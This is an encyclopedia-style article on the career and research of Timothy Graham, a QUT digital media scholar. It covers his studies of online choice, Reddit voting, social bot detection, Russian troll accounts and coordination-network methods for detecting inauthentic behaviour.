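# Timothy Graham: career and research of a digital media scholar at Queensland University of Technology

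## Training in sociology and early research on online choice

Timothy Graham is an Australian researcher who trained as a sociologist and studies social media using both social theory and computer methods. He is Associate Professor in Digital Media at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. According to QUT's profile *Assoc Prof Timothy Graham*, he leads the university's program on Computational Communication & Culture and is particularly interested in online bots and trolls, disinformation, and the ratings and rankings on websites. The public knows him mostly as an expert on bots, through interviews and writing such as *Bots and Moral Panic* (2025), his chapter in a book about trust and misinformation.

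QUT called Graham an Associate Professor on its news pages in February, June, August and October 2026. His profile at the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), *Timothy Graham*, also uses that title. LiSTNR's *Expert warns bots are warping what you see online*, a podcast page from March 2026, calls him "Professor", which looks like loose usage. ADM+S is a research centre spanning several universities, and Graham is an Associate Investigator there. The Australian Research Council, the government body that pays for most competitive university research outside medicine, funds the centre and awarded Graham an early-career fellowship in 2021.

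In Graham's work, a bot is a software program that runs an online account or performs tasks there automatically. RMIT's *The Repost #2* (2025), a newsletter on misinformation that interviewed him, defines bots similarly, as "automated programs that perform repetitive tasks". That definition does not imply deceit, whereas coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the subject of his fellowship, involves groups of accounts acting together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. People can run such accounts by hand, so a deceptive network may contain no bots.

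Graham works in computational social science, which uses large digital datasets and computer methods to study social life. Two of the most common methods are network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom, and machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from examples. According to QUT's staff page *Timothy Graham*, he was a founding member of the International Communication Association's interest group on computational methods and has also convened the cultural sociology group of Australia's sociological association. His earliest research was more sociological than computational.

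### The doctorate

QUT's staff page lists one degree for Graham, a doctorate from the University of Queensland. He completed his thesis, *Technologies of choice: The shaping of choice on the World Wide Web*, in 2016. His supervisor was Paul Henman, whose doctorate was about computers and policy in Australia's Department of Social Security. The two later published together.

In his thesis, Graham studied how the design of a website shapes the choices people make on it. In his view, a site sets up the experience of having a choice by fixing which options a visitor can compare, on what scale, and with what knowledge of other people's decisions. He called this a "logic of choice". In *Platforms and hyper-choice on the World Wide Web* (2018), he recounts why he did not accept either the view that a site steers its visitors and in effect decides for them, or the view that it is a neutral marketplace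 where free individuals pick what they like.

For evidence, Graham examined websites and their features, including star ratings, reviews, counters of page views and purchases, and prompts to log in with an existing social-network profile. He found a group of very large sites, including Amazon, that seemed to go beyond choice as people ordinarily understand it. He did not develop that observation in the thesis but took it up in the 2018 article, which he published after moving to the Australian National University (ANU).

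### Engines and cameras

The article starts with the abundance of consumer choices. The psychologist Barry Schwartz counted 275 varieties of cereal and 285 kinds of cookies in his local supermarket, and earlier writers had used "hyper-choice" to mean this sort of glut and the paralysis it can cause. Graham extends the term to how large platforms change what a choice is, who produces knowledge about the options, and what it means to be a chooser.

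Graham argues that review sites such as Yelp and TripAdvisor work more like engines than cameras, although they appear only to display diners' opinions of existing restaurants. He takes this central image from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had applied it to financial theory. An engine drives a market, while a camera records a market that would look the same without it. Graham's first reason concerns comparison.

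People need a common scale to choose between unlike things, and sociologists call the making of such scales commensuration. Graham takes his main example from Susan Scott and Wanda Orlikowski, who studied TripAdvisor's effect on the hotel trade. The trade put a manor-house hotel and a pub with rooms in different classes and separate guidebooks, so they hardly counted as competitors. TripAdvisor scores both on one scale, so travellers can now compare them, and the older industry categories matter much less.

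Platforms also offer several scales at once. When Graham was writing, the novel *Allegiant* stood fourth on Amazon's Kindle best-seller list, although 8,241 reviews had given it an average of three stars out of five. A shopper who finds no useful rating can sort by popularity, or failing that by sales. These tools need a lot of user data, which produces a loop in which more visitors leave more data, more data makes comparison quicker and easier, and easier comparison brings more visitors. The same tools would be of little use on a small site with few users and few options.

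The loop depends on unpaid work. Graham borrows the term "produsage" from the media scholar Axel Bruns to describe activity in which people produce a site's content by using it. On eBay, for instance, some sellers refused bids from buyers with a feedback rating below ten. Buyers had to build a reputation before they could choose freely, and each step added to the information eBay could show everyone else.

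Graham describes Yelp's "like" button as what the philosopher Bruno Latour calls an "offer of subjectivation", an invitation to become a certain kind of person, which the reader is free to ignore. In his example, a user he calls "Jane D." reviews a café, Coffee Anthology, and uploads photographs of her visit, each of which has a "like" button. When someone looking for coffee clicks the button, they evaluate Jane's picture, appear as someone who likes the café's food and drink, and add to what later visitors can learn about the place.

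That freedom matters to the argument, which here draws on Michel Foucault's idea of a power that works without orders, by arranging the setting in which people act freely. TripAdvisor's contributor levels are a clearer example than the "like" button. The site counts each member's contributions and shows a level, such as "Level 5 Contributor", on their profile. Members who care about the label will write more reviews, as the company wants, without being told to. Logging in through Facebook ties the activity more closely to the person, since a "like" for a hotel then comes from a named individual whose friends can see it.

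The account of commensuration is the best-supported part of Graham's argument, because it draws on Scott and Orlikowski's study of an actual industry. His account of what happens to users has much weaker support. Graham inferred the meaning of the "like" button from the page itself, without data on who clicked it or why. Someone might click because the photograph is pretty, and a screenshot cannot show whether they did so for that reason or because they had taken on an identity as a consumer. Graham denies that platforms cause or determine such identities, and says only that users "may" absorb the outlook of a site's operators.

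Graham illustrates the claim that platforms expand choice with the very specialised services that freelancers sell on PeoplePerHour. He does not test the claim, though it could be tested by counting the businesses or services on offer before and after a review site arrives. He limits the article to consumer choice in wealthy, mostly Western countries. He also excludes recommender systems, the software that picks items for each user, which is a large omission, especially for Amazon.

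*Affording choice* (Graham and Henman, 2018) broadens the evidence for this argument with a study of 500 top-ranking websites. Its key term is "affordance", meaning what a design makes easy, hard or impossible for the person using it. A price filter, for example, makes it easy to compare prices, which is laborious on a site without one. Visitors may feel they are choosing freely and objectively while the layout and the algorithms behind it "nudge" them in particular directions.

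The paper's main contribution is its argument about inequality. Websites are designed for visitors with certain capacities, which people have to different degrees. Graham and Henman argue that sites built for a capable chooser may therefore reproduce existing social inequalities. This is plausible, but a survey of 500 designs can show only what sites make available. Establishing whether poorer or less practised users end up with worse choices would require data on what those users did.

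### Voting on Reddit

Reddit supplied data of that kind. It is a social news site made up of topic communities called subreddits, where users can vote each post or comment up or down. The votes affect how visible a contribution is and show its author what the community thought of it. In 2021, after moving to QUT, Graham published two papers on these votes. One is about how votes affect people, and the other is about how people interpret them.

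Graham and Jenny Davis, a sociologist at ANU, tested whether votes affect emotion. They took data from the three most popular subreddits in October 2018 and drew a random sample of users who had each written at least 50 comments. For each user, they compared comment scores with the emotional tone of what the user wrote afterwards, which they measured with software that rates text as positive or negative.

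Davis and Graham used a form of Granger causality test, which compares two forecasts of a series, here a user's emotional tone. One forecast uses only the past values of that series, and the other adds the past values of a second series, here the vote scores. If the addition improves the forecast, the second series is said to "Granger-cause" the first. The variant they used lets the delay between the two series vary, which suits people who may return to a site after ten minutes or after three days.

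Vote scores predicted later emotional expression for 14.5% of the users. Upvotes preceded more positive language, and downvotes preceded more negative language. In a separate analysis of 50,000 randomly chosen comments from each subreddit, downvoted content drew more engagement than upvoted content. Davis and Graham saw a paradox in these findings, since users who violate a community's norms suffer emotionally but also get more attention.

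The first result is better evidence about behaviour than anything in the papers on choice, though it is narrower than the word "causality" suggests. The test found no such link for more than 85% of the sampled users, and the 50-comment minimum skews the sample towards heavy users. Votes could also help predict tone without causing it, since a discussion that turns hostile could produce both the downvotes and the angry replies. Davis and Graham ran the model in reverse and found that tone did not predict votes, but they had already considered that direction extremely improbable, so the check adds little. They also acknowledged that the month fell just before the US midterm elections, and that karma, Reddit's running total of each user's votes, probably adds to the effect of any single score.

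Other researchers have since found signs that votes, including downvotes, can do some good. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* describes a study by three marketing researchers suggesting that negative feedback on Reddit could moderate extreme views. This need not contradict Davis and Graham, because a person can sound gloomier after a downvote but argue less fiercely. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes? Downvotes? No Votes?*, compared whole communities instead of individuals. Discussion was most demagogic in political subreddits with no voting, and more civic where users could vote up, or both up and down. They studied 155 million comments from 55 political forums between 2010 and 2018, a far longer record than Davis and Graham's one month in three subreddits. These results make it hard to use the emotional effects of downvotes as an argument for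 removing them from Reddit.

In the second of Graham's 2021 papers, *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, Graham and Rodriguez (2021) studied what votes mean on Reddit by analysing over half a million comments that contained words such as "upvote" and "downvote". Reddit's official etiquette asks users to upvote what contributes to a discussion and not to downvote something just because they dislike it. Graham and Rodriguez found that users rarely use or talk about voting as Reddit intends, and instead make and enforce their own rules.

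Graham and Rodriguez group these practices under four themes: the culture of the platform, the vote as a device that prescribes conduct, the vote as value in material form, and the vote as part of a user's sense of self. The last theme resembles the "offer of subjectivation" on Yelp, but here the evidence comes from users' own words. "Sociomateriality" in the title refers to the view that a technology and the social practices around it cannot be separated, so the voting arrows have no meaning apart from what Redditors do with them.

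The half a million comments contain only what people say about voting. Most votes come without any explanation, and people who comment on voting may well be those with a grievance about it. In an experiment reported in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, Lu (2026) showed 180 people a request for advice about a family conflict, with a reply, in a Reddit-like display, and asked how they would vote and why. Of the 147 who upvoted, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 found it valuable and 39 liked it. Only one wanted to make it more visible in the forum, although Reddit's sorting system uses upvotes to increase visibility. One participant upvoted with the comment "I think it is comforting but not that helpful".

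Lu's figures support Graham and Rodriguez's main finding that the official meaning does not govern how people vote. They also suggest that "rarely" may be too strong, at least for advice, because nearly a third of the upvoters said they upvoted a reply because they judged it valuable, which is close to the standard in Reddit's etiquette.

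## Research on social bots and online networks at the Australian National University

After his doctorate, Graham became a postdoctoral research fellow at ANU in Canberra, where he belonged to both a social science research school and a computer science one. He held the post by 2017, when he published a study of anti-vaccination pages on Facebook with the sociologist Naomi Smith, and had moved to QUT by 2019. His author page at Policy Forum, a public policy website, lists his research topics at ANU, including the influence of social bots on Twitter, the anti-vaccination movement, machine learning for predicting violent crime, and methods of network analysis that draw on social theory.

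This work took most of its questions from sociology, such as what makes an account a social actor, along with the habit of reading posts in context before counting them, and used algorithms from computer science to handle millions of posts. The crime research draws most heavily on computer science. In *A Decision Tree Approach to Predicting Recidivism in Domestic Violence*, Wijenayake, Graham and Christen (2018) tried to predict which offenders would reoffend. A decision tree sorts each case through a short series of questions, for instance about earlier offences, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. Police or social workers can follow the reasoning, which is harder with most machine learning. However, any model that predicts reoffending this way is trained on official records, which omit many assaults.

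### Software for mapping online networks

Graham had already worked with the ANU sociologist Robert Ackland while at the University of Queensland. At Ackland's group, the Virtual Observatory for the Study of Online Networks (VOSON Lab), the two created SocialMediaLab, a package for the statistical programming language R, with major contributions from Chung-hong Chan. The group later renamed the package vosonSML because the old name sounded too generic, according to VOSON Lab's *vosonSML*. Bryan Gertzel now maintains it, and Graham remains a listed author.

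The package works in three steps. "Authenticate" identifies the researcher to a platform's application programming interface (API), which supplies the platform's data to other software. "Collect" downloads posts into a table. "Create" turns the table into a network of nodes, which the researcher defines, and the links between them, called edges.

The size of a Twitter network depends on what its nodes represent. In a 2022 example, VOSON Lab collected 100 tweets with the hashtag #auspol, which Australians use for politics, and 75 of them were retweets. With tweets as nodes, the network has 170 nodes and 100 edges, because a retweeted post is included even if it was not among the 100 collected. With users as nodes, it has 160 nodes and 120 edges, since one tweet can mention several people. A third version, which links users to the hashtags and people they mention, has 53 nodes.

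Ackland, Gertzel and Borquez (2025) give another example in *Introduction to vosonSML*, using comments on a German broadcaster's video about the Australian bushfires of early 2020. The network has 522 nodes, but most people were addressing only the video. When they keep only the replies from one commenter to another, 417 of the nodes lose all their connections.

The software also depends on what platforms allow. The 2022 version could collect tweets, but *vosonSML* (Gertzel, Ackland and Graham, 2025) describes a release that supports Mastodon, YouTube, Reddit and ordinary websites, without mentioning Twitter.

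### Could bots help democracy?

In their 2017 book chapter, *Do socialbots dream of popping the filter bubble?*, Graham and Ackland also asked whether socialbots, programs that pass for people on social media, could promote deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should reach decisions by reasoning with people who disagree with them. People in a filter bubble see mostly material they find congenial, which hinders such reasoning. A bot could in principle help by showing them other views. The title plays on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, where androids are hard to tell from humans.

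Seeing an opposing view is only the start of deliberation. A bot that hides what it is also deceives the citizens it is supposed to help, but one that discloses it may be easier to ignore. Graham and Ackland studied a related question with Florian Muhle of Bielefeld University from 2017 to 2019. According to QUT's *Socialbots and political actors*, they asked whether a computer can simulate a political citizen at all. They combined computational sociology with membership categorisation analysis, the close study of how people in a conversation categorise one another.

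### The #DebateNight study

By then public concern was mostly about bots that manipulate elections. In *#DebateNight*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) examined Twitter during the first US presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, on 26 September 2016. Over two hours, from 15 minutes before the debate to 15 minutes after it, they collected every tweet with at least one of eight hashtags, a total of 6,498,818 tweets from 1,451,388 users.

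To find bots, they used BotOrNot, a tool later renamed Botometer. It compares more than 1,000 features of an account, including its activity, language and contacts, with those of accounts that people have already labelled "bot" or "human". It then gives a score from 0 (very unlikely to be a bot) to 1 (very likely). Rizoiu and colleagues set up four groups for comparison:

| Group | Definition | Accounts | With a clear party leaning | Republican share of these |
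|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Score of 0.2 or less | 499,822 | 11,972 | 55.1% |
| Bot | Score of 0.6 or more | 17,561 | 435 | 57.5% |
| Protected | Only approved followers can see posts | 45,316 | 1,245 | 53.0% |
| Suspended | Twitter suspended the account by July 2017 | 10,162 | 265 | 58.1% |

The bot group made up 1.2% of all users. About 60% of users belonged to none of the four groups, mostly because their scores fell in the middle.

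The researchers inferred users' party leanings from their hashtags. They read the 1,000 most common hashtags in context and classed 93 as pro-Democrat and 86 as pro-Republican. For each user, they subtracted the number of Democratic hashtags from the number of Republican ones and divided by the total, giving a score between −1 and 1. They counted users with scores below −0.4 or above 0.4 as partisan.

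Influence was harder to measure, because Twitter attributed every retweet to the original tweet, even when the user had seen it through someone else's retweet. Rizoiu and colleagues estimated the probability that each retweet came from each earlier tweet in the chain. An earlier tweet gets a weight of m × e^(−rt), where m is its author's number of followers, t is the time since it appeared, and r sets how quickly the weight falls over time. Dividing by the sum of all the weights turns this into a probability. A chain of five tweets could have spread in 24 ways, and a chain of about a hundred could have spread in roughly 10^156 ways, so they devised a recursive calculation that avoids listing them.

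Suppose a tweet has two retweets, and the second is equally likely to have come from the original or from the first retweet. The original scores 1 for the first retweet and 0.5 for the second (0.5² directly and 0.5² through the first retweet), for a total of 1.5. The first retweet scores 0.25. Because the probabilities are squared, the score is an index of influence rather than a count of the retweets that descend from a tweet, which would be 2 for the original. A user's influence is the average score of their tweets.

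The method's ranking of users had a correlation of 0.88 with their real influence in simulated data, where the true paths were known. It also identified influential users whom simpler measures miss. The actor Seth MacFarlane started no chain of retweets in the data but ranked in the top 0.01% because of what he retweeted, and an account with two followers reached the top 1% with a single tweet that drew 18 retweets.

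The average bot was 2.5 times as influential as the average human. Bots also tweeted more and used more partisan hashtags. The average pro-Republican bot was twice as influential as the average pro-Democrat one, although the most influential users overall were more likely to be pro-Democrat.

These are averages per account. The human group was 28 times the size of the bot group, and Rizoiu and colleagues did not calculate the total influence of either. They measured retweeting, which does not show whether anyone changed their vote. The party results are also uncertain because they rest on only 435 bots. The two-point gap between bots and humans in Republican share is small enough to be due to chance. The paper also reports that pro-Republican bots were more politically engaged than pro-Democrat ones, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12), above the usual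 limit of 5%.

### How reliable are bot scores?

The main objection to studies of this kind is that the scores mislabel many people as bots. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran Botometer every day for three months on 4,134 accounts, including politicians and self-declared bots. They then adjusted the mix to 15% bots, an earlier estimate of the share on Twitter as a whole. At a cut-off of 0.76, 41% of the accounts classified as bots were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots.

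If only 5% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would make about 70% of the flagged accounts human, because there would be many more humans to mislabel. #DebateNight used a lower cut-off of 0.6, which should flag more bots but also more humans. However, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested a later version of the tool and found that it distinguished bots from US politicians much better than from German politicians.

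In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected 121 accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of vaccine tweets. They found that humans ran 116 of them, with no sign of automation, and that the other five were harmless. In April 2018, less than a year after Rizoiu and colleagues obtained their scores, Botometer rated 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at a cut-off of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that Botometer-based studies have investigated only false positives. They did not examine #DebateNight, so this conclusion is too sweeping to apply to it, but their evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who relies on the scores.

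Rizoiu and colleagues checked 100 accounts with scores above 0.5 by hand, found several humans, and raised the cut-off to 0.6, which reduced misclassification by 3%. They also warned that the tool often scores organisations as bots, and accepted this because they wanted to find "highly automated" accounts. But they had defined socialbots as software made to look human, and a newspaper's account does not fit that definition.

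If the mislabelled accounts belonged to ordinary people, they would make a real difference between bots and humans look smaller, but accounts belonging to news outlets and campaigns could produce the difference by themselves. The follower counts suggest that large accounts had some effect, since bots had ten times as many followers as humans on average but a lower median, 190 against 253. The finding that bots tweet more is partly circular because BotOrNot uses activity as one factor in scoring accounts.

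The objection does not affect the method for estimating influence or the results on party leaning among all users, because neither uses bot scores. The comparisons between bots and humans are best read as comparisons between accounts with high and low bot scores in 2016. In his later method at QUT, Graham looks for coordination between accounts instead of relying on bot scores.

Researchers still use the scores. *Tu crois que c'est vrai* (2025), a French study of reactions to fake news, reports a manual check of 272 accounts with scores above 0.4, of which only 11 looked like bots. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots* (2026) averages its results over cut-offs from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, which makes the choice of cut-off less arbitrary but cannot correct the scores.

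### Russian trolls and edit distance

The introduction to #DebateNight describes two well-known accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", as bots. Kim, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing user identity via time-sensitive semantic edit distance (t-SED)*, studied the agency's accounts as trolls, which they define as mostly human or partly automated. Twitter had already identified these accounts, so the researchers examined what role each one played, not whether it was genuine.

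Researchers at Clemson University had sorted the accounts into types. Kim and colleagues studied the three most active types: right trolls, who imitated Trump supporters; left trolls, who tried to divide Democrats; and news feeds, which posed as local news services. Together these included 733 accounts and 1,737,210 English-language tweets. They aimed to identify an account's type from its tweets alone.

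Biologists compare DNA sequences by counting the changes needed to turn one into another, and sociologists adapted this "edit distance" to compare careers and daily routines. Kim and colleagues then applied it to the words in tweets. Turning "I love music" into either "I like music" or "I hate music" takes one substitution, so the ordinary edit distance is 1 in both cases, even though "like" is much closer in meaning to "love" than "hate" is.

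Their version charges less for swapping similar words. The cost is 1 minus the similarity of the two words, which depends on how often they appear in the company of the same other words. If "love" and "like" had a similarity of 0.8, and "love" and "hate" 0.3, the distances would be 0.2 and 0.7. (These numbers are invented. In practice opposites often keep similar company, which is a weakness of the measure.)

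The result is then multiplied by e^(θ × time gap), where θ sets how fast distance grows with time. With θ at 0.1 per day, a gap of 20 days multiplies the distance by about 7.4. "I like music" from 20 days ago would then be 1.48 away from today's "I love music", further than a same-day "I hate music" at 0.7. The formula includes time because words change their meaning. The hashtag #MeToo, for example, meant something quite different after October 2017.

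To classify a tweet, the program finds the nearest labelled tweets and takes the majority type. It then gives the account the majority type among its 50 sampled tweets. Kim and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of accounts of each type that it finds. The new method's average score, with the three types weighted equally, was 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for a standard statistical classifier.

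Most of that gain came from the time factor. Ordinary edit distance scored 0.47 without it and 0.76 with it, and word similarity added only another 0.02. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that topics and meanings drifted. The account types may also have been active at different times, as the Clemson researchers had found, in which case a tweet's date alone would help identify the type. The test included only 22 news feeds, but they account for a third of the averaged score.

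The team also drew maps that place similar tweets close together. In September 2016, right trolls' tweets formed fairly tight clusters, while left trolls' tweets were spread across the map. Both sides used racial politics: some right trolls promoted Black support for Trump, and left trolls posed as Black Lives Matter activists. By April 2017 the types were much harder to tell apart, and Kim and colleagues could not explain why. They conclude that left and right trolls worked together. The overlapping subjects on the maps fit that conclusion, but the maps cannot show who planned the tweets.

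### Government websites and anti-vaccination pages

Graham used hyperlink networks in his work with Paul Henman, his doctoral supervisor. For *The web ecology of the online state*, they started from 75 Australian government websites and followed links in and out of them, using data from late 2012. The resulting network had 15,344 websites and 171,543 links. Only 14.6% of the sites were governmental, while 50.7% were commercial. The proportions partly reflect the method, which included any site that linked to one of the 75, but they do show how much of the web around government is non-governmental.

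An earlier study by Henman, Ackland and Graham, *Networks of Communities and Communities of Networks in Online Government*, mapped over 19,000 websites around UK government. The most important cluster included data.gov.uk, Wikipedia, *The Guardian* and Reddit.

Smith and Graham's anti-vaccination study examined people's activity on six popular Facebook pages. The data covered almost 300,000 comments on about 14,700 posts from Australian and North American pages, according to Medical Xpress' *New insight into the thinking of anti-vaccination activists* (2018). Using a statistical model that groups words into topics, they found moral outrage and a belief that vaccines were harmful and that government and media were hiding it, which they compare to conspiracy thinking. About three-quarters of the participants were women, according to an estimate based on historical census data.

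Most users commented on a few posts and did not return. The comment networks were still "small worlds", in which a few steps connect almost any two people, so information could spread fast. The press release overstates the finding when it calls the networks "immune to outside influences". A network of this shape can stay connected when some members leave, but its shape does not show whether the members would listen to a doctor.

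In *unsocial media*, Graham (2018) asked whether Facebook was responsible for children's illness and death from preventable diseases, and answered "Probably not". He was more concerned with how platforms shape the way people acquire knowledge before they decide about vaccination or voting, a question close to that of his thesis.

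## Appointment at QUT and the fellowship on coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Graham was working at QUT by 2019 and belongs to its School of Communication and Digital Media Research Centre. Research Data Australia's *Dr Timothy Graham*, a catalogue entry written after he won his national fellowship in 2021, lists him as a senior lecturer. QUT (2023) called him an associate professor in a news release of 5 September, so he was promoted in the two years between. The news site Crikey still used the older title when it interviewed him about the Voice to Parliament debate, so he may have been promoted late in that period, or the title may simply have been out of date.

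### Bushfires and lockdowns

Two Australian controversies in 2020 made Graham a regular media source. During the bushfires that January, Twitter users spread the hashtag #ArsonEmergency to claim that arson, not climate change, was to blame. Graham and his colleague Tobias Keller looked at about 300 accounts using it. In *Bushfires, bots and arson claims* (2020), an article for a general audience, they reported that many of these accounts behaved suspiciously compared with accounts using other bushfire hashtags.

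Weber and colleagues later studied the same argument and found that the active accounts were predominantly human. Supporters of the arson story seemed to engage in trolling, although both sides used aggressive language. These findings supported the suspicion of organised mischief more than the suspicion of bots.

The second case concerned Daniel Andrews, then premier of Victoria, who imposed a long lockdown during the state's second wave of COVID-19. His critics tweeted #DictatorDan and #DanLiedPeopleDied, and his supporters #IStandWithDan. In *#IStandWithDan versus #DictatorDan*, Graham, Bruns and colleagues (2021) combined network analysis, bot detection and software that rates emotional tone with a close reading of tweets. Using a dataset of about 397,000 tweets, they found that small groups of highly partisan users were mainly responsible for getting the hashtags to trend.

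Each side accused the other of using bots. In The Conversation, the researchers reported finding 50 anti-Andrews bots and 11 pro-Andrews bots among the 1,000 most active accounts for each hashtag. Together these bots sent 308 tweets, less than 0.1% of the total. Bot scores are unreliable, but even if the detector had missed four out of five bots, and the missed bots had tweeted as often as the others, bots would have sent less than 0.5% of the tweets.

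The evidence on fake accounts run by people is weaker. According to QUT (2020), about 19% of the accounts using each of the two hostile hashtags were created in 2020, compared with 10.7% of those using #IStandWithDan. The researchers thought it likely that anti-Andrews activists had created "sockpuppets", extra accounts that make a few people look like many. But people who joined Twitter because they were angry about the lockdown would also have had new accounts, so the gap fits either explanation.

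Graham was at least as worried about the news media. He described a "vicious feedback loop" between Twitter and partisan coverage, in which outlets report on a hashtag pushed by a few people and their stories spread it further. In September 2020, for example, Sky News used the nickname "Dictator Dan" in a headline.

### The fellowship

Cases like these show why counting bots is a poor way to find manipulation, and Graham's fellowship project deals with coordination instead. The fellowship is a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), which the Australian Research Council (ARC) gives to researchers in the years after their doctorate. The ARC approved the $452,000 award on 9 September 2021, according to its official award notice, *Combatting Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour on Social Media* (2021).

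The notice, from October 2021, gives a three-year term from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024, and the project's page at QUT lists the same years. The catalogue entry for the grant, an Australian Research Council *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award* (DE220101435), gives an end date of 31 December 2025. The later date may reflect an extension made after the notice.

The project starts from the claim that existing methods cannot detect operations that hide by co-opting ordinary users, groups and social movements. It aims to distinguish genuine activity accurately from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to trace how material from malicious actors spreads across platforms. The first aim is difficult for any method based on behaviour alone, because a real person whom an operation has won over posts much like anyone else.

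### How the Coordination Network Toolkit works

Graham and QUT's Digital Observatory, which supports research with online data, released the first version of the project's main published tool in 2020, before the fellowship began. *The coordination network toolkit* (Graham, Hames and Alpert, 2024), produced with funding from the DECRA, sets out the full method. The software is free and open source. It reads Twitter data directly, and data from other platforms if the researcher puts the posts into a table with each post's author, time, text and links.

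The result is a coordination network, a map of accounts in which two are linked when they repeatedly do the same thing within a short time of each other. They need not follow or mention one another. The researcher first chooses what counts as the same thing:

| Behaviour | What two accounts must do |
|---|---|
| Co-tweet | Post the same text |
| Co-similarity | Post similar text |
| Co-retweet | Repost the same post |
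| Co-link | Share the same web address |
| Co-reply | Reply to the same post |
| Co-post | Post anything at all |

Co-posting is not evidence of coordination. It shows the most coordination that two accounts could have had, given when they were active.

For co-tweets, the software ignores capitalisation, extra spaces and mentioned usernames, so an account that pastes one message into replies to twenty people still produces twenty matches. Co-similarity allows for changes of wording by dividing the number of distinct words two posts share by the number of distinct words in the two posts combined. "Reopen the schools now" and "reopen the schools today" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6.

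The toolkit uses a sliding time window, usually 60 seconds. It takes each post in turn and looks for matching posts by other accounts within the chosen time of it. Dividing the day into fixed one-minute blocks would separate posts made at 12:00:58 and 12:01:02, even though they are only four seconds apart.

The software then counts the matches and records them as links with a direction and a weight. Suppose account X posts 100 times within a window and account Y makes one matching post. An undirected network has a single link between them, and if its weight is 100, Y looks like a close partner of a spammer. The toolkit instead draws one link from X to Y with a weight of 100, because X coordinated with Y 100 times, and another from Y to X with a weight of 1.

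Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2022) had dealt with the same problem by leaving out some links between very active and less active accounts. Graham and colleagues object that this discards information analysts need, such as the one-sided pattern of bots that always post after the account they amplify. If the analyst keeps both links, however, a rule that drops weak links would remove the one from Y to X but keep the one from X to Y. Y would then stay on the map unless the analyst also requires the relationship to be mutual.

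One map can show different behaviours as separate links, so two accounts might have one link for shared web addresses and another for reposts. When the paper came out, the toolkit could not yet combine behaviours this way, so the researchers used other software. The calculations are fast enough for an ordinary laptop. Preparing 7.2 million tweets took about 11 minutes, and building a co-link network from them took another 18 seconds.

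### The #ReopenAmerica test

To evaluate the method, Graham and colleagues applied it to the 2020 protests against COVID-19 restrictions in the United States, which Magelinski, Ng and Carley had already studied. Using the earlier study's search terms and dates, they collected 9,058,611 tweets from 2,949,118 accounts. They linked accounts that had done the same thing within 300 seconds of each other at least five times. That left 7,280 accounts, about 0.25% of the total, with 26,513 links between them.

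The largest cluster opposed the protests. Its members retweeted the same warnings about reopening too fast. Another cluster consisted of 28 outlets of Canada's Global Television Network. They had all 756 possible links between them and coordinated through 4,070 co-retweets and 843 shared web addresses.

The method also found the three campaigns from the earlier study. The first was a group of 15 Australian news accounts, nearly all belonging to 7News, with 202 of 210 possible links between them. The second was a Mexican campaign against single-use plastics, which was in the data only because the search term "liberate" also matched the Spanish *libérate*. In the third, Indian tax inspectors separated from their families by the lockdowns asked for the right to transfer between offices.

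The direction of the links showed that the 7News Brisbane account often posted more than the Canberra, Perth and Townsville accounts in the same time window, and about as much as the Sydney and Melbourne accounts. Graham and colleagues could not tell whether Brisbane had a central role or was merely in the middle of an automatic posting program's list.

This is a reasonably convincing test of whether the toolkit finds coordination. It provides little evidence about the fellowship's first aim, because the clusters the paper describes in detail are news organisations and people campaigning openly. The data contained no accounts already known to be fake, so the researchers could not calculate how many such accounts the method catches or how often it links people by accident. They acknowledge that two users may share the same article at the same time because they disagree about it. To address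 this, they suggest requiring two matches at once, such as the same link and the same hashtag.

They also call for a proper statistical framework, since nobody yet knows what separates strong coordination from weak, or how that varies between platforms. As a starting point, they suggest a 2021 proposal by David Broniatowski, who compared the time gaps between two accounts' posts with the gaps expected by chance. Such a test has to correct for the number of comparisons, and Broniatowski used a standard method to do so. Without a correction, the usual 5% threshold would flag about 1.3 million of the 26 million or so pairs among 7,280 accounts, even if none were coordinating. The toolkit's minimum of five matches also reduces coincidences, but it is a rule of thumb, and five matches are much weaker evidence of coordination between two accounts that post all day than between two that rarely post.

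### Choosing the time window

The length of the window is also a rule of thumb, and researchers have used anything from one second to several weeks. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven windows between 10 seconds and one day on 14 datasets from verified information operations whose participating accounts were already known. They linked accounts that had reposted the same thing within each window, used a program to sort the accounts into communities, and checked what share of each community belonged to the operation.

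Short time windows produced the purest communities but detected almost nothing in some campaigns. With the smallest windows, communities made up mostly of known operators appeared in more than 80% of the time periods for two campaigns, labelled Egypt/UAE and Ghana/Nigeria, but in almost none for the Armenian one. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but mixed in more ordinary users who happened to repost the same material. The purity figures somewhat overstate how well every setting performed, because they exclude the periods in which no such community appeared.

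Panayiotou and colleagues also found that overlapping windows did no better than separate blocks. However, they merged each block with the next before looking for communities, which by itself reunites many posts on either side of a boundary, so the toolkit's sliding window may still be useful. They did not test Graham's software, and they looked only at reposts. Their result about window length matters more for his work. A 60-second window suits campaigns run by software or by people working to a tight schedule, but finding nothing with it does not rule out a slower campaign.

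### Genuine groups also coordinate

Activists also coordinate, which is a more basic problem that no window can solve. They agree on a hashtag, share a petition and post at an arranged hour. The software's documentation, PyPI's *Coordination Network Toolkit*, mentions protest movements and communities of interest as examples of coordinated activity. A link on the map therefore cannot show that anyone is being deceived, so judging authenticity requires other evidence.

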